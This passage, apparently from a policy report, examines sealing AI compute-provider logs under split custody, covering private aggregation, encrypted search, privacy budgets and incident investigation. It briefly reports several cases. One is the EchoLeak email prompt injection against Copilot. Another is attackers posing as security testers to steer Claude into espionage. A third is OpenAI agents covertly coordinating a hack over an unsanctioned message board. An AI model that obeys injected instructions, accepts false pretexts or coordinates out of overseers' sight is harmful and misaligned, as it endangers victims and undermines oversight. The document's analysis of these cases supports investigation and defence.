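A correct total of 15 could still cover several unrelated jobs, just as a single provider's bill could. Heim and colleagues also want providers to estimate how fast a customer is computing, because a developer could do part of its training with one provider and then move to the next. The custodians could add up these rates the same way they add up the totals.

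### From a research prototype to Firefox

Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh tested Prio on five servers in the United States, Ireland and Germany. It was 5.7 times slower than a system with no privacy protection, while a comparable system that used older zero-knowledge proofs was 267 times slower. They suggest that several organisations could use Prio to calculate a statistic about all their customers without showing each other any customer's data. The compute providers would use it in this way.

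Prio can also calculate averages, measures of spread, and counts of the values in each of several categories. Regulators could use these to learn how much compute each industry uses, or how many customers exceed a certain size. An exact median is harder, because each participant's submission would have to be very large.

In 2020 the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), the non-profit that runs the web security service Let's Encrypt, helped build a Prio system that let health authorities measure how well COVID-19 exposure alerts worked. Phones sent shares of their data to two servers run by different organisations. Geoghegan (2022), in *Exposure Notifications Private Analytics*, explains that ISRG and its partners put one server on Amazon's cloud and the other on Google's. Software on one cloud had to exchange credentials four times before it could fetch data from the other, and a mistake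 in setting this up could have undermined the privacy protection. Errors were also hard to find, because the system was designed so that corrupted intermediate results looked like valid ones.

Mozilla now uses the same approach in its Firefox browser. The browser splits each measurement into shares for two servers, one run by Mozilla and the other by ISRG's Divvi Up service (Pitman 2023, *Divvi Up is providing privacy-preserving metrics for Firefox*). Each server adds up its shares, and Mozilla combines the two sums.

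*Production Multi-Party Computation Is Here* (Jones and Geoghegan, 2026) states that Divvi Up had processed more than 4.5 billion reports by July 2026, with peaks above 450 million a week. *Production Multi-Party Computation via DAP* (Geoghegan and Jones, 2026) estimates that one of the two servers costs about $2,000 a month in cloud fees at 100 million reports a week.

If a hundred compute providers each submitted one figure a day for each of 100,000 customers, they would send 70 million reports a week. The costs might differ from Firefox's, because Firefox combines many users into one result and the regulator would want a separate total for each customer. The costs would still probably be tiny for companies that run data centres.

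Jones and Geoghegan say the hardest part was finding an independent organisation to run the second server. Mozilla's *Built for Privacy* (2023) also stresses the need for a partner that is independent and trustworthy. A scheme for compute provider logs would need several such partners, and they would have to be willing to handle court orders as well as software.

### Searching and filtering split data

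Other systems can search split data or select records from it. Dauterman, Feng and colleagues (2020) designed *DORY*, a search tool for encrypted file storage, after surveying five companies that offer encrypted storage, email or chat. All five wanted to let users search files on the server, but none had found a method that was both fast and private enough.

DORY gives two servers copies of a table with a row for each document and columns that show which words it contains. Suppose a user wants column 3 without either server learning this. In a simplified version of the method, the user asks one server to combine columns 1 and 3 with the $\oplus$ operation used in the Clipper chip, and asks the other for column 1. Combining the answers cancels column 1 and leaves column 3. Each server sees only a random-looking selection of columns. DORY uses function secret sharing to keep these requests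 short, and encrypts the table with keys that only the users hold.

The surveyed companies had considered what would happen if a subpoena forced every server operator to hand over its table and record all future searches. The table would remain encrypted, and the company could shut down the search service to protect later searches.

*Waldo*, by Dauterman, Rathee and colleagues, is a closer match for compute logs, which contain many readings over time. It uses three servers and keeps the data secret if at most one is dishonest. It can count or add up records that meet several conditions. For example, an investigator could ask how many hours in March a customer's chips ran at over 90% of capacity with little internet traffic, which would suggest training.

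| System | Task | Measured time | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prio, 5 servers | Process one person's answers to 434 yes-or-no questions | Under 2 ms | – |
| DORY, 8 servers | Search 1 million documents for a word | 0.86 s | About $0.05 per user per month, with 45,000 documents each |
| Waldo, 3 servers | Apply 8 conditions to 1 million records | 11.8 s | $0.15–0.27 per query for data transfer |

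The rental of 20,000 chips described earlier produced 864 million readings in a month, about 800 times as many records as in the largest Waldo test. Storing one hourly average for each group of eight chips would reduce that to 1.8 million records. Waldo's running time grows roughly in proportion to the number of records, so a query with eight conditions would then take about 20 seconds.

Waldo cannot return individual records, which would be a useful restriction here. Faisal, Zhang and colleagues, in *TVA*, describe a later system that can also calculate a separate total for each key, such as a customer's account number. De Viti, Sheff and colleagues (2025) are working on methods for billions of records. Dauterman, Feng and colleagues (2020) and Dauterman, Rathee and colleagues (2022) warn that the published code for DORY and Waldo is not ready for production use.

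DORY and Waldo also hide the search terms from the servers, which is a drawback for a custody scheme because a custodian needs to know whether an agency is asking about the customer named in its court order. Hiding the terms makes more sense for a doctor who searches patient data and has good reason to conceal which condition she is looking for. Waldo's servers can see who is asking and that the query filters by account, and they can refuse to answer, but they cannot see which account it is. Custodians would also need to see the account number or receive a zero-knowledge proof that it matches the order.

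### A token for one search term

Investigators sometimes have no suspect. For example, they might know only the network address from which someone controlled the attack on the hospital. If the logs are sealed and labelled by customer, the investigators would have to open every customer's records to find that address.

In 2004 Brent Waters and three colleagues proposed an encrypted audit log that investigators could search one term at a time. It uses identity-based encryption, in which any text can serve as a public key. The provider encrypts each record with a separate key, then encrypts that key and a fixed marker using each searchable term in the record, such as a network address, as a public key. An investigator who receives the private key for a term, called a search token, tries it on every record. If the marker appears, the investigator also gets the key to read that record, while records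 without the term stay encrypted.

Custodians could issue tokens jointly. In a common form of identity-based encryption, the token for a term $w$ is $H(w)^s$, where $H$ turns the term into a group element and $s$ is the master secret. If custodian $i$ holds the Shamir share $s_i$, any sufficiently large group $S$ can calculate

$$H(w)^s = \prod_{i \in S} \left(H(w)^{s_i}\right)^{\lambda_i}$$

These are the same weights $\lambda_i$ as in threshold decryption, and nobody has to reassemble $s$.

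Unlike the servers in DORY, these custodians see the search term and can compare it with the court order. But a token for a network address would open every record that contains the address, including those from outside the period the order covers. Adding the date to each term would limit a token to one day, so a week's search would need seven tokens.

Trying a token on every record is slow for a large log. *Encapsulated Search Index* (Aronesty, Cash and colleagues) describes an index that investigators could search almost as fast as an unencrypted one. Anyone can build the index with a public key, and the key holder grants tokens without learning anything else about the document.

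Some faster designs leak information through the pattern of searches and updates. Dauterman, Feng and colleagues give the example of an attacker who emails someone the single word "flu" and watches which entry in the encrypted index changes. If the same entry changes when a confidential email arrives, the attacker knows that email also contains the word. Similarly, someone watching a compute provider's index could sign in from a known address, see which entry changes, and recognize later sign-ins from that address.

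### How repeated questions expose a customer

The result of a calculation can reveal its inputs even if those inputs were protected. Bluemke and colleagues distinguish input privacy, which keeps data unreadable during processing, from output privacy, which prevents someone from inferring the data from the result.

Suppose a regulator asks how much compute all energy companies used and gets 940 units. It then asks about all but one of them and gets 925, so the excluded company used 15. Requiring each question to cover at least fifty companies would not help, because both questions cover large groups. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh describe a version in which an attacker forces one participant offline and compares the totals before and after. In another attack, the attacker blocks everyone except the target and participants whose figures the attacker already knows. An agency could similarly subpoena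 the figures of providers A and B and subtract them from the total.

Yes-or-no answers can also reveal an exact total. If the total is a whole number between 0 and 100, a regulator can find it with seven threshold tests by halving the range each time, even if the masking protocol works perfectly on every test. The custodians could prevent this by allowing only the threshold set by law and testing it once per reporting period.

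For statistics about large groups, they could add random noise before releasing the answer. The usual standard is differential privacy. If $M$ is the noisy calculation, then for any two sets of data $D$ and $D'$ that differ by one customer, and any set of possible answers $R$,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in R]$$

A small $\varepsilon$ means the answer looks much the same whether or not a particular customer is in the data. If no customer can use more than 100 units, a common method with $\varepsilon = 1$ adds or subtracts a random amount that averages 100 units. A national total of 10,000 units would be off by about 1% on average, which is accurate enough for most policy purposes.

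The same noise would make a single customer's total of 15 useless. Differential privacy hides any one customer's contribution, which is what the threshold test is meant to measure. The custodians could therefore use noise to protect national statistics, but for enforcement questions they would have to rely on strict limits and a court order.

Noise also protects less as the regulator asks more questions. If the regulator asks the same question 100 times and gets fresh noise each time, the average is about ten times more accurate than a single answer. Custodians can repeat the first answer, but the regulator could rephrase the question. Custodians therefore need a query budget, under which they add up the $\varepsilon$ of every answer and refuse further questions once the total reaches a fixed limit. Jones and Geoghegan say that organisations need privacy experts to set such budgets, even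 with standard software. Waldo does not support differential privacy, because its servers would have to prove that they had added the noise correctly.

### Who chooses the questions

A government that can compel custodians to open a record may also be able to compel them to answer a question. Its lawyers could argue that a single number is less intrusive than a customer's file. The government might also order the custodians to exceed the query budget.

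Search tokens would let the government search every customer's logs at once, much as police used Google's location records to find a suspect in the *Chatrie* case. A provider worried mainly about surveillance might therefore allow totals but not searches.

Bluemke and colleagues use the term "recursive oversight problem" for the risk that appointing an overseer creates "another, even more knowledgeable entity" that could misuse what it learns. They propose combining input privacy with proof that the calculation ran correctly, so that an auditor learns only the result of an agreed test. For example, a custodian that adds up random shares helps produce the customer's total without learning anything about the customer.

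Bluemke and colleagues treat the choice of tests as part of "flow governance", the rules about who may change how information is used. If the regulator could add any question, it could eventually extract most of what the logs contain. A legislature could instead fix the permitted types of question and require public notice and the custodians' agreement before anyone adds a new type. The custodians' software would need to enforce the list, which is another reason for each custodian to use a different program.

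To enforce the budget, someone also has to keep a record of previous questions. For national statistics, the custodians can publish that record. For investigations, a complete record would show which companies the government suspects, and a custodian who kept it would become the knowledgeable overseer that Bluemke and colleagues warn about. The custodians could keep that record in shares too, and calculate whether a new question fits within the budget without reading the old ones.

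## Investigating incidents when the logs are split

When investigators already know which company rented the chips, they can ask the custodians for seven named records. But many investigations start with much less, perhaps only a victim, a rough time and a network address. A scheme that opens only named records is much more useful late in such an investigation than early on.

### What investigators need to find out

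After an AI agent or a rented cluster causes harm, investigators first need to know which customers were involved and whether there are other victims. They then have to work out the order of events and who was responsible. To prevent a repeat, they also need to know why the agent acted as it did.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* sorts the possible causes of an incident into three groups. Some are flaws in the system, such as bad training data or faulty code around the model. Others come from the agent's circumstances, such as a web page containing malicious instructions. The rest are errors in how the agent noticed, understood, decided or acted. Investigators need different logs for different causes, but timestamps, identifiers and locations help with every cause.

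| What investigators need | Most useful records | Who usually has them |
|---|---|---|
| Other customers and victims | Sign-in addresses, network traffic, account details | Compute provider, deployer |
| A timeline | Timestamps, shared identifiers, calls to tools | Compute provider, deployer, services the agent used |
| The person responsible | Identity and payment records, the prompt that started the task | Compute provider, deployer |
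| The cause | Prompts, outside content, reasoning traces, records of software changes | Deployer, developer |

Sealing compute logs would have little effect on efforts to find an incident's cause. One example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Researchers found the flaw and Microsoft fixed it, but outsiders still can't tell whether Copilot misidentified the instructions as the user's or identified them as foreign and followed them anyway. To find out, they would need the prompts and reasoning traces, which a compute log does not contain.

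A timeline usually requires logs from several companies. Chan and colleagues suggest that a deployer's logs are better for understanding how a tool affected the agent, while the tool provider's logs may show more about what the tool did. In the hospital attack, the hospital's own records might lead to a small hosting company, whose sign-in log might lead to the compute provider. The investigators could not send an order to the compute provider until they had read the hosting company's response.

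Finding the right account doesn't establish who is responsible. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) points out that an agent can carry out dangerous instructions from a trusted user who has signed in properly. A stolen account or a malicious web page could lead to the same actions, and investigators could tell these cases apart only by examining the prompts and other inputs.

Outside investigators sometimes can't identify even the account behind an incident. The research organisation Transluce publishes notable cases of AI agents acting on the public internet. Its *Incident Investigations* includes a possible case from October 2026 in which an agent searched five historical newspaper archives through another website, with "Model and operator unknown". The searches look harmless, but investigators could know just as little about an attack. If the traffic came from rented machines, the compute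 provider could match the IP address and time to a customer.

### Searching before there is a suspect

Suppose the hospital investigators have a network address and know the attack took place in the first week of March. The provider has 10,000 customers and seals one record per customer per day. To search for the address by opening records, the custodians would have to open all 70,000 from that week, which takes 210,000 partial results under a 3-of-5 rule. The investigators would then hold a week of sign-in details for at least 9,999 customers who had nothing to do with the attack.

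A judge should refuse such an order, but the investigators cannot narrow it until they know which customer to name.

The search tokens described earlier would solve this problem, but they work only for terms the provider indexed when it sealed the logs. Investigators often don't know in advance what they will need to search for, as Microsoft found in 2023.

### Storm-0558

In May and June 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read email from 22 organisations and more than 500 personal accounts. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the American ambassador to China. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and industry experts that studied major cyber incidents for the US government, describes the group as affiliated with China. The board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) explains how investigators reconstructed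 the attack.

The hackers had a stolen Microsoft key for signing login tokens, which show that a user has already signed in. A separate flaw in Microsoft's software let them use the key to forge tokens for almost any mailbox in the company's Exchange Online service.

The State Department discovered the intrusion using a log of access to its mailboxes. Microsoft included this log only in a premium licence. The department's security team had written a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that looked for programs accessing mailboxes in unusual ways. On 16 June the rule raised several alerts. The activity could have been normal, and the rule had produced false alarms before, but the team investigated and contacted Microsoft.

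Few, if any, of the other victims had bought the log. Buying it would not have been enough, because somebody also had to analyse a very large number of entries. The State Department's rule worked because it had continuous access to the entries and could compare them with a normal pattern. If custodians had opened the log only in response to an order, nobody would have had a reason to request an order.

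Microsoft at first assumed that the hackers had stolen passwords or broken into users' devices. On 26 June it realised that they were signing their own tokens. Its systems no longer signed anything with the stolen key, so any new token signed with it had to be forged. Microsoft could then search its logs for that signature. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that only Microsoft could identify most of the victims.

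That search covered every customer and used a clue nobody had expected to need. If Microsoft had sealed its logs by customer name, it would have had to ask the custodians either to open everyone's records or to approve a new kind of search during the emergency.

### What the missing logs could have shown

On 23 June, Microsoft told the Commerce Department that hackers had taken the department's data two days earlier. Logs that Microsoft later supplied showed access from 6 June. Commerce wanted to check for itself, but it had no premium licence, so Microsoft had never collected the detailed log for the department's mailboxes. Microsoft could switch the log on, but it would only cover activity from then on. British investigators had the same problem and could not verify what Microsoft told them about earlier activity.

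The starting date is also uncertain. Microsoft said the intrusion began on 15 May, but the board heard that it may have begun earlier, since companies typically kept these logs for only 30 days.

Nobody has established how or when the hackers stole the key. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses, including a dishonest insider and a quantum computer. In *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023), the company said the hackers had probably found the key in a file saved when a system crashed in 2021. It added that, because of its retention policies, "we don't have logs with specific evidence of this exfiltration". In March 2024 it corrected the account, saying it had never found a crash file containing the key.

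These gaps arose because Microsoft had deleted the logs or never collected them. Split custody would not have caused them, since custodians can still open a sealed log, even if they do so late.

The board recommended that cloud companies provide basic security logs at no extra charge and keep them for at least six months. It recommended keeping logs of access to important signing keys for as long as each key is in use and for at least two years after it expires. Ten years may be appropriate for some valuable logs. Keeping logs that long would also give governments much more to demand, so there is a good case for sealing the older records, which would let the company keep them as evidence without holding them in readable form.

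In the Storm-0558 case, the hackers also ran part of their operation on a server rented from an American hosting company. By 21 June, five days after the State Department's alert, the government had used legal process to get a copy of the server's disk. The copy revealed another compromised State Department account. Split custody of usage logs would not have blocked the government from getting this copy, because the disk held the customer's own files, not the host's records about the customer.

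### An espionage campaign visible in the prompts

In September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its programming agent. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the company's threat intelligence team uncovered an operation against about thirty organisations. Anthropic believes a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. A few of the intrusions succeeded, and Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work.

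The hackers divided the operation into small tasks and told Claude that it was helping with legitimate security testing, so a single prompt could look innocent. Each victim could see only the attack on its own network, but Anthropic could read and connect activity across accounts. Over about ten days, it traced the extent of the operation, banned accounts, and alerted victims and the authorities.

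Anthropic's prompt logs were decisive. Anthropic kept them as the deployer, so splitting custody of compute logs would leave them readable. The compute logs would have helped little, because the hackers' requests were a small part of the load on the chips that served Claude.

If the group had instead run a downloadable model on rented chips, the compute provider's sign-in and traffic records might have been the only outside evidence linking the thirty attacks. Investigators would have needed to search those records before they had a customer's name.

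Outside security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail for them to check its account. Outsiders played a larger role in 2026, after OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a several-day hack of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Two employees of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a contractor for the safety group Redwood Research investigated the incident for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Records of chip use might have helped show when the agents were running, but not what they wrote to one another.

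### How long five custodians take

Suppose investigators send a valid order to five custodians at the same time, and the custodians answer after 2, 9, 20, 50 and 100 hours. Under a 3-of-5 rule, the investigators can read the records after 20 hours, when the third answer arrives. Under a 5-of-5 rule, they have to wait 100 hours for the slowest custodian.

Investigators often need several rounds, because they use what they find in each record to decide where to look next. The last column of the table covers three rounds, assuming the same delays in each.

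| Custodians needed | One round | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 9 hours | 27 hours |
| 3 of 5 | 20 hours | 60 hours |
| 4 of 5 | 50 hours | 150 hours |
| 5 of 5 | 100 hours | 300 hours |

These times exclude the work of getting each order from a judge and assume that every custodian is available. If the fastest one is offline, the third answer arrives after 50 hours instead of 20, so a 3-of-5 scheme needs at least four custodians that can respond quickly.

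With three rounds, a 5-of-5 rule takes ten days longer than a 3-of-5 rule. Hackers could use that time to steal more data or wipe the machines they had rented.

### Reporting deadlines

Several laws require AI developers to report serious incidents within a fixed time. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives them 72 hours. The governor signed the final amendment in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. California's law gives them 15 days, according to AGORA's unofficial copy, *California SB 53* (2025). Both laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if the developer discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

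The EU AI Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems and for the most powerful general-purpose models. For the general-purpose models, the Act requires reports "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice adds specific deadlines.

| Rule | Ordinary deadline | Shorter deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | 24 hours for imminent danger to life or of serious injury |
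| California, SB 53 | 15 days | 24 hours for imminent danger to life or of serious injury |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems, once those rules apply | 15 days | 10 days for a death; 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU code of practice, most powerful general-purpose models | 15 days | 10 days for a death; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

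A 3-of-5 rule, at 20 hours, meets all of these deadlines, although it leaves only four hours before a 24-hour one. A 4-of-5 rule would miss the EU's two-day deadline by two hours, and a 5-of-5 rule would miss New York's 72-hour deadline by 28 hours.

Sealed compute logs would rarely make a developer miss a deadline. In New York, the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so. The state's reporting form is only required to cover the date, a short description, why the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Because the developer can amend the report later, it could file on time and explain the details after the custodians unseal the logs.

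A drawback of the same wording is that the developer may not know enough for the deadline to start running if the evidence of an incident is in a sealed log.

These rules apply to AI developers and, in the EU, providers of AI systems, but not to compute providers as such. In New York and California, a "frontier developer" is someone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than $10^{26}$ operations. Google is a compute provider that also trains large models, so it has duties as a developer. Under these two laws, a firm that only rents out chips has no duties, so it doesn't have to open its logs to help a customer finish a report.

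The company that rented 20,000 chips would probably be outside the state laws too, because it used only about $1.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations in its month of computing. Even if it had attacked the hospital with someone else's frontier model, that model's developer would have to report only certain severe incidents, such as a loss of control that caused injury.

Cloud companies have separate cybersecurity duties. The EU's NIS2 Directive, for example, requires them to send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident affecting their services, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A provider whose security team could not read its own recent logs might struggle to prepare the fuller notification in time.

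A provider could reduce the delay, or the harm it does, in several ways. Each would give a government something new to demand.

### A readable window for the security team

The provider could leave new records readable for a month and then seal them. During that month, its security team could search across all customers, follow unexpected clues, and run detection rules like the State Department's. This is the only remedy here that would have allowed both the discovery of Storm-0558 and Microsoft's search for other victims.

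On the day of the State Department's alerts, a 30-day window would have reached back to 17 May and missed the first known access by two days. A 90-day window would have included it. The provider would still have the older records in sealed form, and the custodians could open them once investigators knew which customers to name.

Split custody doesn't protect records in the window, because a government could get them all with an order to one company. If the provider keeps records for a year, a 30-day window exposes about 8% of them at any moment. But an agency that served an order every month would eventually collect a full year of records.

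American agencies could also extend the period in which the records are readable. Under the Stored Communications Act, an agency can, without a judge's approval, require a provider to preserve its existing records for 90 days while the agency seeks an order, and can renew the request for another 90. The provider would probably have to keep the readable copies of those records even after the date it had planned to seal them.

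To reduce this exposure, the provider could run its detection rules inside confidential computing hardware that releases alerts but not the underlying records. However, its staff would lose some freedom to explore the records, and an agency could demand a new rule that raises an alert whenever a particular customer signs in.

### Standing consent to certain searches

Customers could agree in their contracts to a few narrow searches that custodians may run without a separate order. For example, the custodians could check every customer's logs for a network address used in a known attack. If their software approved these searches automatically, the results could arrive in minutes. They would go to the provider's security team and the affected customers, who could then decide whether to call the police.

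This would help with the first stage of the hospital investigation, but only if somebody anticipates the right searches. An index of network addresses would not have supported the State Department's comparison with normal behaviour. It would not have helped find the forged Microsoft tokens either, unless somebody had also thought to index signing keys.

An agency could exploit the arrangement by submitting an activist's address as a search term and claiming it belongs to an attacker. Once the security team received a match, the agency could subpoena the result from the provider. To guard against this, custodians could require independent evidence of an attack before they accept an address, and could publish the addresses they searched for once the danger has passed.

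The agency might also ask a court to order a search directly. Custodians who ran similar searches every day would struggle to argue that one more was a burden, and government lawyers might argue that customers had already consented. The contracts should therefore limit customers' consent to security searches whose results stay with the provider and its customers, though a court could still order disclosure.

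### Emergency release with later review

If an attack is still disrupting a hospital, 20 hours may be too long to wait. American law allows a provider to give customer records to the government voluntarily if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure. A custody scheme could include a similar exception and have a judge review the disclosure afterwards.

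One way to provide emergency access would be to encrypt each log key a second time, to an emergency key that any two custodians can use. In the earlier example, this would cut the wait from 20 hours to 9. However, every record would have this second encrypted copy of its key, even if no emergency ever occurred, and the cryptography could not restrict its use to real emergencies. A government that could compel two custodians could therefore open the whole archive. Under the earlier illustrative assumptions, its chance of success would rise from 5.8% to 26%.

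Keeping the threshold at three and paying custodians to have staff on call would be safer. If three custodians could answer within an hour, the scheme would be faster than the two-custodian version and would avoid its weaker key. The main new risk is that people woken at night with a life at stake will check an order less carefully. Criminals already take advantage of this kind of urgency. In 2021 Apple and Meta gave customer data to hackers who had forged emergency requests from the police.

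A later review cannot take back data that an agency has already read, and it can deter abuse only if it happens soon and has consequences. Between 2003 and 2006, the FBI used more than 700 "exigent letters" to get telephone records, often when there was no emergency. The Justice Department's inspector general did not make the practice public until 2007.

Custodians could make the review harder to avoid by setting a deadline when they release the records. If no judge confirmed the emergency within two days, their software would notify the customer automatically. A non-disclosure order could block the notice, but the agency would have to explain itself to a judge to get one.

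### Preserving records without reading them

When an incident is discovered, the custodians could keep the relevant records past their normal deletion date without opening them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* similarly recommends that deployers store complete logs for a limited period and extend it if an investigation needs more time. As of 2025, Anthropic kept prompts and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies.

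Preservation would have addressed part of the problem in the Storm-0558 case, where old logs no longer existed. It would not have helped with records that Microsoft deleted before anyone knew of the intrusion, and it does not stop an attack under way. But it gives investigators time to get a proper order, which reduces the need for a hasty emergency release.

For a scheme that destroys each month's key on schedule, preservation creates a technical problem. Keeping the March key for one suspicious customer would also keep every other customer's March records readable. The custodians can avoid this by moving the selected log keys to a new joint public key, $Y'$, without revealing them. In the ElGamal scheme, each custodian $i$ in a group of $t$ picks a random number $s_i$ and publishes

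$$a_i = g^{s_i}, \qquad b_i = \frac{(Y')^{s_i}}{c_1^{\lambda_i x_i}}$$

Multiplying these values together gives a new encrypted pair:

$$c_1' = \prod_i a_i = g^{s}, \qquad c_2' = c_2 \prod_i b_i = M \cdot (Y')^{s}$$

Here $s$ is the sum of the random numbers. The denominators cancel the old encryption while the numerators add the new one, so $M$ is never readable in between. The custodians can then destroy the March key on time and keep only the selected records.

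Preserving logs reveals nothing immediately, so a court may approve it much more readily than disclosure, and for many more people. In May 2025 a federal judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, so they could be used as evidence in a copyright lawsuit brought by The New York Times and others. The order affected users who had nothing to do with the case, and OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations lasted until late September.

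A government could demand that custodians preserve every customer's logs in case they became useful. It could then seek orders years later to open them, or copy the encrypted files and wait for a way to break the encryption. Custodians should therefore accept only preservation requests that name a customer or a short period, and give each preservation key an expiry date that only a judge can extend. A court could still order custodians to preserve more, but it would have to tell them openly enough that they could object.

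## Keeping fewer readable logs instead

A provider does not need five custodians to reduce what a government can take from it. It could delete more of its logs, encrypt them with keys only its customers hold, or use hardware that hides data from its own staff. It could also keep ordinary logs and rely on the law to limit what officials may demand. Companies already use all four methods, though mostly for other kinds of data.

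### Collecting less and deleting sooner

In April 2023 Swedish police came to the office of Mullvad, a virtual private network provider, with a warrant to seize computers holding customer data. Mullvad showed them that it kept no such data, and they left with nothing. The company charges every customer the same monthly fee and identifies accounts only by number, so it can collect payment without recording what anyone does.

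A compute provider can't go that far because it charges by use. Heim and colleagues note that providers bill for machine time in units as short as a second, and sometimes for data moving in and out of the cluster. Once the customer can no longer dispute the bill, the provider could keep only the totals.

For the rental of 20,000 chips, keeping only hourly averages for each chip would reduce the month's readings from 864 million (173 gigabytes) to 14.4 million (2.9 gigabytes). Keeping only daily totals for the whole customer would leave 30 numbers. An agency that demanded the log would then learn how much the company had rented, but neither the agency nor accident investigators could tell from it whether the chips were training a model or serving users.

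Sign-in IP addresses are harder to cut from the readable logs. The provider could store a hash of each address mixed with a secret key, which would let its staff check for a known attacker's address without reading the others. But IPv4, the older and still common type, has only about 4.3 billion possible addresses, so anyone who obtained the key could hash them all in minutes and recover the ones in the logs. Destroying the key would prevent this, but staff could then no longer check for an attacker's address.

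Other companies may also have copies. According to Heim and colleagues, providers share customer records with other firms to prevent fraud and assess credit risk, and with outside vendors for marketing. An agency could send its order to one of those firms even if the provider has deleted its own records.

Until the logs are deleted, the provider's staff can read all of them and a court can make the company produce them. After that, nobody can read them, including people investigating an attack like Storm-0558. A provider can also lose control of its deletion schedule, as OpenAI did in 2025.

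### The New York Times lawsuit

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to build AI models, and other news organisations later joined. This is a private copyright case rather than a government request, and it concerns the prompts and outputs that OpenAI stores as the deployer of ChatGPT, not logs of compute use. But a court could similarly order a compute provider to keep logs that its policy would otherwise delete.

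OpenAI normally erases a chat within 30 days after the user deletes it. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang suspended that deletion with a preservation order on 13 May 2025, and *NYT lawsuit forces OpenAI to keep 20M ChatGPT chats* (Gülen, 2025) reports that District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 26 June. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) says the order covered users of the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and most businesses using OpenAI's programming interface (API). It did not affect API customers with "zero data retention" agreements, because OpenAI never stored their prompts or the answers. A promise to delete data after 30 days therefore protected users much less than not storing it.

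The two sides later agreed that OpenAI no longer had to keep new chats (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order*, 2025). OpenAI says the requirement ended on 26 September 2025. In October it still held some chats from April to September 2025, in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could access.

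The news organisations also wanted to read chats, and OpenAI says they first demanded 1.4 billion. *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (Сизов, 2026) reports a request for 120 million, which OpenAI negotiated down to 20 million. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) describes the 20 million as a random sample of consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024. The sample ends almost six months before the preservation order, so OpenAI was probably keeping most of these chats anyway because users had not deleted them.

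OpenAI offered to search the sample for text from Times articles and hand over only the matches, or to provide general data on how people had used ChatGPT. The Times rejected both, and Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reported that the company would comply while it appealed. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* confirms that it complied after the district judge ruled on the appeal. The company first removed or masked personal information, and it restricted what the Times could copy or print.

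In July 2026 the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI for hiding and destroying evidence, according to *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026). According to Сизов, they complained that OpenAI had blacked out so much of the sample that it was unusable. They also allege that, before the lawsuit, OpenAI had built a database of about 78 million anonymised chats for its own analysis. If so, a deletion policy would have to cover research copies as well as the original logs. In November the parties were waiting for a ruling on whether the judge could decide the case without a trial, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

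Split custody would not have made it technically impossible to comply with such an order. With a separate key for each chat and a 3-of-5 rule, opening 20 million chats takes 60 million partial results, which ordinary computers could calculate within hours. To resist the order, the custodians would have had to object in court, as OpenAI did.

### Keys that only the customer holds

While resisting the order, OpenAI announced that its long-term plans for ChatGPT included client-side encryption, in which the user's device encrypts messages. The company wrote that this would keep chats "inaccessible to anyone else, even OpenAI". But it also planned automated checks that could pass serious cases, such as threats to someone's life, to a small team of human reviewers. A government could try to use that exception by demanding that the checks also flag a particular person's chats.

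OpenAI does not appear to have released this encryption to consumers by late 2026. In October it introduced "locked chats", which users open with a four-digit PIN. Tronco (2026), in *ChatGPT now lets you lock private chats with a PIN*, explains that the lock hides a conversation from the user's ordinary chat history but adds no end-to-end encryption. OpenAI keeps the chat for as long as before and has the same legal obligations.

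OpenAI has gone further for businesses with Private Safety Processing, which it previewed in August and describes in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Prompts and outputs stay on the customer's own systems. In another version, still under development at the time, OpenAI would store them encrypted with keys that only the customer has. Software looks for misuse across related conversations and sends OpenAI only the type and severity of a problem. Customers can then investigate with their own records and decide whether to share them. OpenAI would still keep images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for human review, because the law requires it to report them. It planned to begin the rollout in September. The design did not cover consumer plans, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

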